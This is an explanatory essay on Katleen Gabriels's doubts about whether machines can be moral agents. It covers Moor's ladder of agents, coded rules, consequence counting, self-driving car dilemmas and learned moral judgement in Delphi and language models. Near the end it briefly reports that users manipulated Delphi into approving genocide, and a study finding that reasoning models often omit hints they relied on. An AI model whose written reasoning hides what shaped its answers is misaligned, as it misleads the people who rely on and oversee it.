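# Katleen Gabriels on whether machines can learn morals and be moral agents

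## Who is Katleen Gabriels, and what would a moral machine be?

Katleen Gabriels is a Flemish moral philosopher at Maastricht University who studies how morality and computer technology shape each other. She is best known for a book on ethics and artificial intelligence, *Regels voor robots* (2019), published in English as *Conscientious AI: Machines Learning Morals* (2020). In related columns, interviews and lectures, she has questioned whether engineers can build a machine that makes sound moral decisions, and has held designers responsible for the moral effects of what they make. The first concern belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how people can make machines capable of moral decisions. Researchers in that field use the term artificial moral agent for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when deciding what to do.

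### Career

Gabriels studied Germanic philology in Leuven and moral sciences in Ghent, then completed a doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in 2014, according to Maastricht University's profile page, *Katleen Gabriels*. The doctoral research dealt with Second Life, an online world that people inhabit through avatars. In *Rules for robots*, a Maastricht University interview about the Dutch book, Gabriels explained that users developed a morality out of reciprocity and the wish to be loved and to excel, and that this morality was not inherent in the virtual world.

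From April 2017 to December 2018 Gabriels worked at Eindhoven University of Technology, where she taught compulsory ethics courses to future designers. The engineering faculty of the VUB gave her the Willy Calewaert Chair for 2018–2019, a one-year post with a series of public lectures. She opened the series on 22 November 2018 with *Waarom is technologie niet neutraal?* (2018) ("Why is technology not neutral?"). The chair also required a publication. In *It's utopian to think that people can make infallible AI* (2019), Gabriels told the technology news site Innovation Origins that she chose to write a book partly because an English translation was guaranteed, and that she began by writing out the lectures.

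She has been at Maastricht since 2019 and an associate professor there since 2024. In one current project, REMIT, she studies the moral underpinnings of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In another, Moral Monitoring (2025–2028), she studies how smart devices for watching over young children and ageing parents change moral norms. Neither project is about whether machines can be moral. She made her main statements on that question between 2019 and 2021.

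### The book

Gabriels launched *Regels voor robots* in Brussels on 25 November 2019. The faculty newsletter, FASoS Weekly, announced the event in *Book presentations Katleen Gabriëls in Brussels and Maastricht*. Both editions are short, at 172 and 174 pages. Gabriels wrote mainly for engineers and computer scientists, but also for the general public, and the publisher recommends *Conscientious AI* as an introductory textbook for undergraduates. The Dutch edition was shortlisted for the Hypatia Prize, for philosophy books by women writing in Dutch, and longlisted for the Socrates Wisselbeker, for the best philosophy book of the Netherlands and Flanders. Franssen, at Delft, wrote an academic review of it, *Bespreking van Gabriels K* (2020). Belgian television invited Gabriels the day after the launch. An article published a day later had a headline, listed in Maastricht University's *Press/Media*,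 that translates as "You can't give machines an ethical code", which is more categorical than anything in her later columns.

The book's description poses two questions: which decisions people should delegate to machines and which they should keep, and from whom self-learning systems learn. According to the description, we can already delegate moral decisions to algorithms. This need not contradict Gabriels's doubts, since people can hand a decision to something that makes it badly.

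The book does not contain a list of rules, though its title suggests one. When the interviewer from Innovation Origins pointed this out, Gabriels replied that the book is a plea for rules, but that no ready checklist exists. Many of the rules it discusses are for engineers and fall under ethics by design, which means dealing with moral questions before and during the design of a technology rather than after its release. In an earlier interview, *Algorithms are neither neutral nor value-free*, JAXenter asked her whether AI needs a moral guideline, after Microsoft's chatbot Tay had begun posting offensive messages. She answered "Definitely!", provided that it came out of a broad public debate and not from one company or a circle of experts.

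In the second half of the Innovation Origins interview, *No excuse for a sensor designer who ignores dark skin tones* (2019), Gabriels said that the book separates what AI systems can already do, what they cannot do yet, and what they may never be able to do, to reduce confusion in the debate. Her shorter texts do not always make clear whether she doubts that machines can do something yet or that they ever will, which is an important difference.

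### The position in outline

Philosophers have argued for centuries about which ethical theory is correct, so an engineer who wants to program one has to take a side. Gabriels made this point in February 2020 in Innovation Origins' column *Tomorrow is good*, and added that there is no "perfect moral blueprint" holding all the data needed to train a machine. Moral rules also depend on context. Maastricht University's late-2020 profile *Algorithm and Blues* gives the example of "Thou shalt not kill", which applies differently in self-defence or to someone in uniform. The people who build the machines are also morally fallible, and in a lecture on machines and morals Gabriels quoted Kant's line that nothing quite straight can come from wood as crooked as that from which humans are made.

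Gabriels is most confident about what her view implies for designers. When asked in December 2019 for the book's most important conclusion, she said it was "maybe" that a design is not neutral and that engineers and their clients are responsible for it. Users share that responsibility but have less power.

Gabriels's wording about machines themselves varies from text to text. In December 2019 she told Innovation Origins that programming a system with moral rules that give the right decision in any context is "not going to work", and called an infallible system a utopia. In February 2020 she described moral machines as interesting thought experiments, but "for the time being, not much more than that". In late 2020 she called formalising ethics into a decision tree "extremely difficult". The Innovation Origins column *Can we teach Artificial Intelligence to make moral judgements?* (May 2021)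 ends by calling the question "highly speculative" for now.

Only the first of these is a claim of impossibility, and it concerns a machine that is right every time, which no human is either. For a machine that only has to decide acceptably in most of the situations it faces, Gabriels gives reasons to expect trouble but no proof that nobody can build it. The blurb of *Regels voor robots* does include the words "perhaps never", but they refer to robots that are aware of themselves and act from free will. The English edition's blurb omits that sentence.

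A machine that makes acceptable decisions, a machine that never errs and a machine with free will are different things, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. Machine ethics has two sets of terms for distinguishing them.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The more widely used set comes from the American philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 sorted machines by the source of their moral character. Czyszczoń's *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (2025) restates the scheme and collects the objections to it.

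The lowest level is the ethical-impact agent, which is any device whose operation does people good or harm, regardless of its inner workings. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one example. The next level is the implicit ethical agent, which has moral limits built into its design. For example, a cash machine that does not pay out more than the account holds prevents a wrong because its engineers did the moral thinking beforehand, though the machine itself contains no representation of wrongness.

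An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, works out which moves are legal and picks the one most likely to win. An explicit ethical agent would do something similar with harms and duties. Researchers have built small ones, including a prototype named Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each possible act, the user estimates how likely it is to please or hurt each person affected, how intensely and for how long. Jeremy multiplies the three figures for each person, adds up the results and recommends the act with the highest total.

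A full ethical agent makes and justifies moral judgements and has consciousness, intentionality (the way a belief or desire is about something) and free will, as an average adult does. Moor knew of no machine that qualified, and he advised researchers to aim for explicit agents.

Critics have attacked Moor's ladder from opposite sides. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already separated moral agency from consciousness and free will in 2004. On their view, Moor's top rung ties agency too closely to human psychology, because an artefact without a mind can be a source of good and evil. Mark Coeckelbergh based the criterion on how a robot appears to the people who deal with it, rather than on properties of the machine itself. Joanna Bryson objected from the other side, arguing that calling machines agents at all invites designers to shift blame onto them, and that AI systems should remain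 tools. Gabriels is closer to Bryson than to the others because she insists that designers are responsible.

Czyszczoń would keep Moor's ladder but also rate each system on its complexity, autonomy and predictability, and look at the relations between the system, its users and the institutions around it. The proposal is meant for regulators, who must decide which duties attach to a system that may change after its release. It helps establish who should answer for a machine, but does less for Gabriels's other concern, because a system can be complex, autonomous and hard to predict without weighing any moral considerations. Czyszczoń places most current applications, from self-driving cars to content filters, among the implicit agents, reasoning that their good behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints.

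### Wallach and Allen's moral machines

The other vocabulary comes from *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009) by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, about a year after publication, Allen explained that machines already approved card payments and allocated hospital resources, and that most of those making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account. Wallach and Allen had the practical aim of finding out how such machines could become morally better, and they tried not to prejudge what morality is.

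They use two dimensions instead of a ladder. One is autonomy, the degree to which a machine acts without direct human control. The other is sensitivity to values, how far it can detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. A machine can be high on one and low on the other. An autopilot has a great deal of autonomy and hardly any moral sensitivity, while a program that helps medical staff think through an ethical case identifies the relevant duties but does nothing by itself.

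Machines low on both dimensions have at most what Wallach and Allen call operational morality, meaning that designers foresee the situations the machine will meet and fix the acceptable response to each. This works in closed settings with few options. In more open settings, designers cannot foresee enough, so the machine needs some capacity of its own to assess moral considerations and respond to them. Wallach and Allen call this functional morality, and it may fall short of full moral agency. Allen did not regard the boundaries as sharp, and left open whether there is any limit to what machines can do.

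Engineers could try to build such a machine in three ways. In a top-down approach, they program an ethical theory or a set of rules into it. This makes the moral commitments explicit, and engineers can use the rules to explain a decision afterwards. But abstract principles conflict with one another and with people's intuitions, so any of them may have to be overridden in a particular case. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, feedback or experience and acquires dispositions to react acceptably. These dispositions matter because no agent has time to compute every consequence of an act. A hybrid approach combines the two, often on different time scales. The machine reacts from disposition, then checks the reaction against principles and adjusts it for the next occasion. Allen thought human morality works roughly this way, and that engineers were a long way from reproducing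 it.

Allen and Gabriels both see no agreement on ethical theory, but they draw different conclusions from this. Allen found "a surprising amount of agreement about practical ethics": a utilitarian, a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist all condemn stabbing the stranger in the next seat on the train. If so, a machine could get a large class of cases right before anyone settles which theory is true. This doesn't settle how far that class extends, and Gabriels's objection is strongest in the hard cases.

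In calling the whole question speculative in May 2021 she was close to the view of the field's own pioneers. Wallach remarked in a podcast, Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines*, that no one had seriously tried to develop a machine that could actually make moral judgements until Delphi, a program that gives verdicts on situations described in ordinary language. Delphi went online in October 2021, five months after Gabriels's column. (It is a severe judgement on prototypes like Jeremy.)

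### Which machines Gabriels doubts

Gabriels has lectured on types of artificial moral agent and the technical, conceptual and ethical challenges they raise, according to VUB's announcement *Siri, What's your advice?*. The February 2020 column also links to a 2000 article on the subject by Allen and two colleagues. But neither that column nor the May 2021 one uses Moor's terms or Wallach and Allen's, so the table applies Moor's classification to statements in which she didn't use it.

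| Moor's kind of agent | What "can machines be moral?" asks | Where Gabriels stands |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact | Does the device do people good or harm? | Yes: every product is "made with morality" (description of the book, 2019 and 2020) |
| Implicit | Can designers build moral limits into it? | Yes, and they should (interviews, 2019) |
| Explicit | Can it reason well with moral considerations? | Doubtful (columns, 2020 and 2021) |
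| Full | Can it be conscious, free and accountable? | Fiction (column, 2020); far off, perhaps never (blurb, 2019) |

Most of the argument is thus about explicit agents, as the February 2020 column shows best. Gabriels opens with *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series in which robots demand rights and can bear moral and legal responsibility, and dismisses it as fiction. She then asks what a computer would need in order to follow the golden rule. It would have to calculate how its actions affect others and judge whether it would want the same treatment itself, while allowing for people's different views and preferences. She does not list real empathy as a requirement. The requirements she does list concern what a program can represent and compute, and better engineering might meet them.

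Gabriels's column of May 2021 is harder to place. In it she considers a machine that picks up moral patterns from millions of scenarios, roughly the bottom-up approach, and finds this insufficient because a convincing moral judgement also needs good arguments. "AI will also have to learn to argue," she wrote, but the column does not say what she means by arguing. If she means producing sound reasons and applying them consistently, an explicit ethical agent could in principle do it, even if no machine does yet. If she means grasping those reasons as a conscious person does, only a full ethical agent could do it, and machines may never become one.

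## Can moral rules be written into a machine?

An explicit ethical agent needs moral considerations to reason with, and the most direct way to supply them is top-down, by programming in a theory or a set of rules. In her February 2020 column for Innovation Origins, Gabriels considered two candidates, the golden rule and the utilitarian principle that an agent should bring about the most happiness for the most people. In an interview two months earlier, she had given a more general argument that starts from the moral failings of whoever writes the rules.

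### The golden rule

Gabriels uses the negative form of the golden rule: do not do to someone else what you would not do to yourself. To apply it, a computer must predict how its actions affect others, allow for their different preferences, and assess the consequences of other people's actions. It must also work out what it wants and does not want itself in various hypothetical situations.

The strangest of these requirements is that the machine have wants of its own. A hospital program that handles test results, for example, might have to decide whether to phone a patient with bad news at eleven at night. The program doesn't sleep and has no health to worry about, so it can't answer "would I want this call?" unless its designers supply an answer. They could give it the preferences of an average patient, but if most patients would rather sleep, the program will also delay the call to a patient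 who wants to know at once.

A program that allowed for individual preferences, as Gabriels also requires, would avoid that mistake. But once it can predict what this patient wants, it no longer needs to imagine what it would want in the patient's place. The designers have replaced the golden rule with another: treat people as they wish to be treated. That rule is easier to program, since predicting preferences is an ordinary statistical problem and the hospital can also ask the patient. But it is no better as a complete guide to morality. A convicted thief does not want to go to prison, and neither would the judge in the thief's place, which is one reason Kant refused to treat the golden rule as a basic principle. Gabriels is right that the golden rule is much harder to apply than to state, but much of the difficulty comes from the rule itself, and a person who took it literally would have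 the same trouble.

### Counting consequences

Utilitarianism looks better suited to a computer because it turns a moral choice into arithmetic, but Gabriels considers it impossible to do this arithmetic in real time for every action in the world. Programmers would have to put a number on how an action affects each member of what Gabriels calls "the moral public", meaning everyone whose welfare counts, and each effect has further effects.

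The amount of computation grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. Suppose that every event can continue in 10 ways, that the program looks 6 steps ahead and that 100 people have something at stake. The program then has to score a million (10⁶) possible chains of events for each of the 100 people, which makes 100 million evaluations for one proposed action. At a billion evaluations per second, this takes a tenth of a second. Looking 12 steps ahead would take about 28 hours, and 20 steps more than 300,000 years. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time.

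Setting a threshold beyond which the program stops estimating would shorten the calculation, but Gabriels finds even the shortened version "unbelievably complex". She adds that terrible suffering may occur just past the threshold, and that we would condemn an act that caused it. Suppose a program controls a dam during heavy rain and looks six hours ahead. It can hold the water back to protect the farmland downstream, or release some now and flood a few fields. If it holds the water back, the full reservoir will spill over in the seventh hour and flood a village.

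| Option | Score up to hour six | Hour seven | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | +40 | −500 | −460 |
| Release some now | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The program holds the water because that option scores 50 points higher at the cut-off, and holding it causes the disaster. Extending the forecast to seven hours would fix this case, but it would still miss a disaster that may come in hour eight.

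Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. Their programs handle it by scoring the position at the cut-off for the dangers it contains, and by searching further where the position is unstable, rather than by searching to the end of the game. A dam program could likewise count a nearly full reservoir as bad in itself. It would still miss some disasters, as would an engineer at the controls.

People cannot trace every consequence either. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, accepted that some key ethical principles seem computationally intractable, because the consequences of any action are practically limitless. They asked how a theory that nobody can implement as a program could be a sufficient guide for human beings. Utilitarians usually reply that the theory defines what makes an act right but does not require anyone to calculate before acting, so people can mostly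 follow habits and rules of thumb that tend to produce good results. If this reply is sound for people, it also applies to machines.

A machine can also stop forecasting when it has to act. *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, is a discussion with two of the founders of machine ethics, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. In it, Michael Anderson recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once told her, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." The Andersons' utilitarian prototype, Jeremy, avoids the forecasting problem by leaving the estimates to the user, so the program's remaining work is easy.

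An engineer who gives up on utilitarianism for Gabriels's reasons will meet related computing problems with duty and virtue ethics. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) covers how outcomes multiply for a utilitarian machine, how much computation it takes to reason with formal rules of duty, and how much it takes to learn virtues from examples.

### The article behind the column

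Where the column mentions increasing the happiness of the greatest number, it links to "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2000. Allen later said that an AI journal had invited him to contribute, and that he had seen a list of topics on which philosophers could help AI researchers, including how to make a machine behave ethically. He was not an ethicist, so he brought in Varner, who was. They began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute theories such as Kant's or Bentham's.

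Gabriels does not name the article, but it is the one Allen, Wallach and Smit cite for the point about limitless consequences. The computational argument against moral machines therefore came from people who wanted to build such machines.

The 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser also proposes measuring success with a moral version of the Turing test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance would predict, the machine fails. They saw that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly. But a machine can pass the test without computing every consequence.

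Allen still thought in 2010 that rules could lead a machine into a "computational black hole", in which it can never gather and process all the information needed to apply them. He proposed combining rules with trained dispositions, and asked whether a machine with part of a moral capacity would be better than one with none. Gabriels's February 2020 column raises this obstacle but goes no further. Their views are closer than they seem, because Allen conceded that a machine able to revise its own principles after a mistake might belong to science fiction. They differ mainly over whether partial success is worth having. Allen has the better case for machines that already approve payments and allocate hospital resources.

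### Fallible makers

In the December 2019 interview with Innovation Origins, Gabriels gave a shorter argument. Rules that produce the right decision in any context will not work "solely because we as human beings are morally fallible". Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People are morally fallible.
2. Fallible makers cannot make an infallible system.
3. So people cannot make a morally infallible machine.

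Nobody disputes the first premise, but the second is false as a general claim. People who make mistakes in arithmetic have built calculators that do not. Machines also beat their makers at chess and Go, and prove theorems that their makers could not. In an interview with Maastricht University, Gabriels herself called AI "absolutely amazing" at computational tasks such as chess.

In these fields, the makers can recognise success without knowing the right answer in advance. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a mathematician or a proof checker can go through a proof line by line. Morality has no agreed measure of success. Allen and colleagues made the same comparison in 2006, when they wrote that a good chess computer wins games, but engineers have no clear task specification for moral behaviour.

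This suggests a better second premise, that makers who cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones cannot know that their machine always gives the right ones. The argument is then sound for disputed questions, but its conclusion is weaker: the makers cannot know that they have built such a machine, though they might still build one. The argument has much less force where nearly everyone agrees.

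Infallibility is also unnecessary. A flawed parent can raise a child who becomes a better person. Gabriels opens the February 2020 column by suggesting that robots could in principle become our "moral mentors" if they ever turned out to be less fallible than people, so she does not rule this out. But in the 2019 interview she questioned the belief that a system's choices will be better than one's own. A Maastricht University article contains the most direct version of the question, how fallible beings could teach a machine to make better moral decisions than they do, but that wording is the article writer's gloss on a line she quoted from Kant.

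Whether a machine can avoid its makers' moral mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. People often know what is right and fail to do it because they are tired, angry or partial to themselves and their friends. A program that follows rules its makers wrote while calm could avoid these lapses, and Gabriels accepted a version of this when she said that self-driving cars will reduce accidents caused by human error and drunk driving. Susan Anderson wants engineers to aim higher than copying human behaviour, since "we are not ideal beings". But if the makers' principles are wrong, every copy of the machine will apply them consistently. Gabriels's worry about fallible makers is most serious in this case, and it applies even if nobody hopes for perfection.

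### Self-driving cars

The best-known test case for coded morality is the trolley dilemma, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and fewer people are willing to do that. Allen, Wallach and Smit thought in 2006 that driverless trains could make such cases one of the first problems in machine ethics.

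Gabriels considers the dilemma of the self-driving car too narrow. Her interviewer described a case from the book in which the car must either plunge into a ravine, killing the couple inside, or send a bus with twenty passengers into it. Gabriels replied that the car could also try to stop, and asked how often any motorist has had to choose between a young pedestrian on the left and an elderly cyclist on the right. She wanted an international rule for cases where stopping is impossible, so that countries would not make different choices. She also objected that the rule "save as many as possible" ignores context, because people decide differently when their partner is the one who will die.

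The objection about partners is weak. It predicts what a driver would do but does not show that a car should do the same, and many people would consider impartiality an advantage of machines. The dilemma's rarity is a better reason to spend less time on it, but a large enough fleet will still meet rare situations. The software will do something in them, and even "brake and stay in your lane" is a rule that somebody chose.

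The interviewer then changed the story, supposing that the bus was full of drug traffickers who would be executed two weeks later, or that the driver had just invented a cancer drug that could save a billion lives. Gabriels dismissed the first as unrealistic and said such thought experiments were not part of the book's purpose. Yet both have the same form as the argument she published in February 2020, in which the decisive consequence lies just past the cut-off. If a car's designers may ignore remote possibilities, so may the designers of a utilitarian program. So her argument is strong only where the later harm is reasonably likely and the program still misses it.

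Gabriels also discussed the Moral Machine, a website on which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. Each visitor judged thirteen scenarios, which varied the number of victims and features such as their age, sex, social status and species. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group of largely Latin American ones, which suggests that the international rule Gabriels wants would be hard to agree on. The participants were volunteers and mostly young men, and the opinions they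 gave are not evidence of what is right.

In 2017, by contrast, a German government ethics commission published twenty rules for automated driving, one of which forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition. Gabriels told the interviewer that this was "a clear rule that I endorse". She also said that the Germans had adopted one result of the Moral Machine, the priority of human over animal life. This is unlikely because the commission finished a year before the results appeared, and it is more likely that the two simply agree.

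Gabriels's endorsement of the ban implies that some moral rules can be built into a machine. She says that a choice based on personal characteristics must never happen, so the rule does not vary with context. Engineers can implement much of it by keeping information about age or sex out of the part of the software that chooses between collisions. They may still need that information elsewhere, for example to predict that a child will run into the road. A car built this way is only an implicit ethical agent, because the commission and the engineers have done the moral reasoning for it.

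The concession is also limited because a ban rules out some options but doesn't choose among the rest, so a car can obey it and still have to hit someone. The German commission held that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, and that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. This is close to Gabriels's position in 2019, since her objection to rules meant for any context is consistent with a list of things a car must never do.

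Until shortly before 2021, Susan and Michael Anderson opposed letting machines act on their own in matters of life and death. Susan Anderson then changed her mind about driverless cars because they would cause fewer deaths overall. She proposed that the majority in each society decide the remaining dilemmas, so that the public would accept the cars. If a majority preferred to save the young, the cars would discriminate by age, which Gabriels and the German commission rule out. Both policies can be programmed, so the dispute is about which rule is right.

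### Duties in narrow domains

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his science fiction, are the most famous attempt at a general code. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless this breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. According to the 2019 interviewer, Gabriels writes in her book that relying on these laws is naive. The Andersons agree, and Michael Anderson pointed out that Asimov wrote the laws to generate stories and spent more time on their weaknesses than on their strengths. For example, the first law forbids a robot nurse from giving an injection, because it hurts the patient slightly, and also from withholding it, because the patient would then fall ill.

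The Andersons object most to the fixed ranking. They follow the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that any of them can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons tried to find one for a single type of medical dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

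The health worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each option gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The Andersons counted 18 possible cases of this kind. They gave a learning program four of them, with the answers medical ethicists agreed on. From these, the program derived the principle that the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The principle also gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14 cases.

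The Andersons built the principle into two prototypes. MedEthEx is an artificial moral advisor that questions the user about a case, converts the answers into scores and justifies its recommendation. EthEl acts on its own, reminding elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and the scores change as the hours pass. When they reach the level the principle sets, EthEl reminds the patient, and if the patient keeps refusing, it alerts the doctor.

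These systems are hybrids, since the programmers wrote in the duties and the programs learned how to balance them. They still counter much of Gabriels's case against coded morality, at least on a small scale. The Andersons did not have to settle which ethical theory is true, because ethicists with different theories agreed on the cases. EthEl does not have to trace endless consequences, because the doctor supplies the few that matter. Stenseke, in *How to build nice robots* (2025), similarly recommends that developers start from the human practice in which a machine will work rather than from a general theory.

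But people still do the hardest part, because MedEthEx relies on its user to judge whether a patient is refusing out of fear or conviction. The interviewers in *Towards Moral Machines* asked whether a finite set of principles would let a machine recognise every morally loaded situation. Susan Anderson answered that the machine doesn't need to recognise them, because in a limited domain the learned principle should cover all its actions, however trivial. That settles when to apply the principle, but not how a machine would work out the scores without help. The fourteen correct answers were also for a dilemma with two options and three duties, which is far more limited than the open-ended situations Gabriels has in mind.

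## Can a machine learn morality from data, and would it then understand it?

Engineers who cannot write down enough moral rules can let a machine learn from examples instead, which is the bottom-up approach. Gabriels considered this in the column that Innovation Origins published on 1 May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To know whether a machine can make moral judgements, we need to know how people make them. There is no consensus on this, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that intuition comes first.
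2. A machine could develop something like intuition by finding patterns in millions of moral scenarios.
3. Some of these patterns will be undesirable. The machine might come to prefer whatever is popular.
4. A convincing moral judgement also needs good arguments, so the machine must learn to argue.
5. People disagree about which reasons are best, so whoever picks the definition of morality and the training data determines the verdict.

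### Haidt's siblings

Gabriels illustrates intuition with Haidt's story of a brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent and with two forms of contraception. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy used the story in interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students for *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), a Lund University report that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The students also heard a story about cannibalism and one about stealing to save a loved one's life, according to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. The researchers expected them to reason calmly about the theft, but to condemn the incest and the cannibalism without being able to explain why.

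An interviewer argued against the reasons students gave for condemning the siblings. If a student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point out that the siblings had used contraception. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable at the start, and 32% did by the end. Many of the others ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

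Gabriels adds that calm conversation and good arguments can change people's minds, and in this study they changed the minds of about four people. She also writes that people become more accepting when they have more time to think and hear well-supported arguments. A 2012 experiment by Paxton, Ungar and Greene supported a version of this, but *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two attempts to repeat it, with 347 and 717 Czech students. Two minutes of reflection did not make a strong argument more persuasive in either attempt.

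Royzman and colleagues doubt that Haidt's students lacked reasons. In one of Royzman's experiments, 21 of 28 students condemned the siblings, and 15 of those 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the siblings or people close to them to suffer. Many had dropped this reason because they thought the interviewer wanted them to assume that no harm would occur. In another experiment, only one of 53 students kept condemning the siblings while accepting both that nobody was harmed and that harmless acts are not wrong.

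McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, reply that Royzman's method wrongly excludes many people who really are dumbfounded. They presented several stories to three samples, from China, India, and mainly the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the story and the sample, between 9% and 36% of participants chose the answer that the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Dumbfounding seems to be real, but less common than Haidt's study suggested.

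Gabriels's demand for arguments does not depend on Haidt being right. If most people condemn the siblings because they expect harm, a database of verdicts records the condemnation but not the reason for it. A program trained on that database may then misjudge cases where the harm is absent or takes another form.

### What would count as winning?

Gabriels models the learning machine on AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then played against versions of itself. After each game it made the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less likely. Gabriels suggests that an algorithm could "play" against moral scenarios in the same way and learn from its mistakes.

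Génova and colleagues (2023), in *Do androids dream of being good people?*, point out that a program can learn from its mistakes only if there is a known goal and a way to tell whether the program has reached it. Suppose two copies of a program argue about whether Anna may break a promise to drive a friend to the airport because a neighbour needs a lift to hospital. Morality has no agreed measure of success, so the developers have to decide which copy wins. If they let the public vote, the program learns what voters like, and if they add up everyone's happiness, it learns utilitarianism.

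The alternative is for the machine to imitate people. Génova and colleagues give the example of a program that grades school essays. Teachers compare essays two at a time, and the program finds a formula that agrees with their choices, so nobody has to define literary quality. Developers train language models partly in this way, with human raters choosing the better of two answers. A system that learns by imitation still has a goal, which is to match the people who supplied the examples.

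A machine trained on people's moral judgments can reproduce their prejudices. Developers could leave sadists out of the sample, but then, as Génova and colleagues argue, they are applying an ethical standard before the machine has learned anything. I agree, though parents do much the same when they choose whom their children spend time with. People must therefore supply some of the ethics, but it doesn't follow that a machine can only repeat majority opinion. Developers could train it on criticism of common opinions, though their choice of criticism would then take the place of majority opinion.

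### Delphi's verdicts

A machine might give acceptable moral verdicts, give good arguments for them, or understand why they are right. In *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi, a model that did only the first. They trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 without special training. For example, Delphi judged that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

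Users soon found that they could get Delphi to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. Talk of happiness probably accompanied acceptable acts in the training data, so the phrase outweighed the word "genocide". In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the researchers described Delphi as predicting the judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledged its pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness.

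Delphi supports both parts of what Gabriels wrote about patterns. A machine can learn a usable moral "intuition" from data, and some of what it learns will be undesirable. The score of 92.1% measures agreement with raters, so it does not count against her warning about popularity.

### Machines that argue

In 2021 Gabriels cited work on modelling legal argumentation and Dutch research on an "argumentation machine" that would recognise fallacies. She described the research as still in its infancy. A language model can now give moral arguments for and against euthanasia, answer objections and apply the same considerations to a new case, all within seconds.

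In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues report that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. These ratings are evidence about what readers like, and fluent writing may have raised the model's scores.

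In *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues tried to measure the quality of models' moral reasoning. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios, such as whether a model identifies the relevant considerations and weighs the trade-offs. How well a model did on mathematics and coding tests did not predict how well it met these criteria. Moral reasoning therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, and developers can't assume it will improve as models get better at mathematics and coding.

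Gabriels appears to have published nothing since 2023 on whether language models can make moral judgements. She contributed a piece to *AI als aanjager van verandering* ("AI as a driver of change"), a report from KVAB, the Flemish academy of sciences and arts, but the piece's title, which translates as "Should there be a right to refuse?", suggests a different subject.

### Do the arguments explain the verdicts?

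According to Gabriels, moral arguments serve to prevent complete arbitrariness and to help others gauge whether prejudice has influenced a judgement. An argument that a machine constructs after reaching its verdict may be good, but it does little to show whether prejudice influenced that verdict.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such gaps in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. The questions were not moral dilemmas, but a model could also leave out that a patient's nationality had affected its advice.

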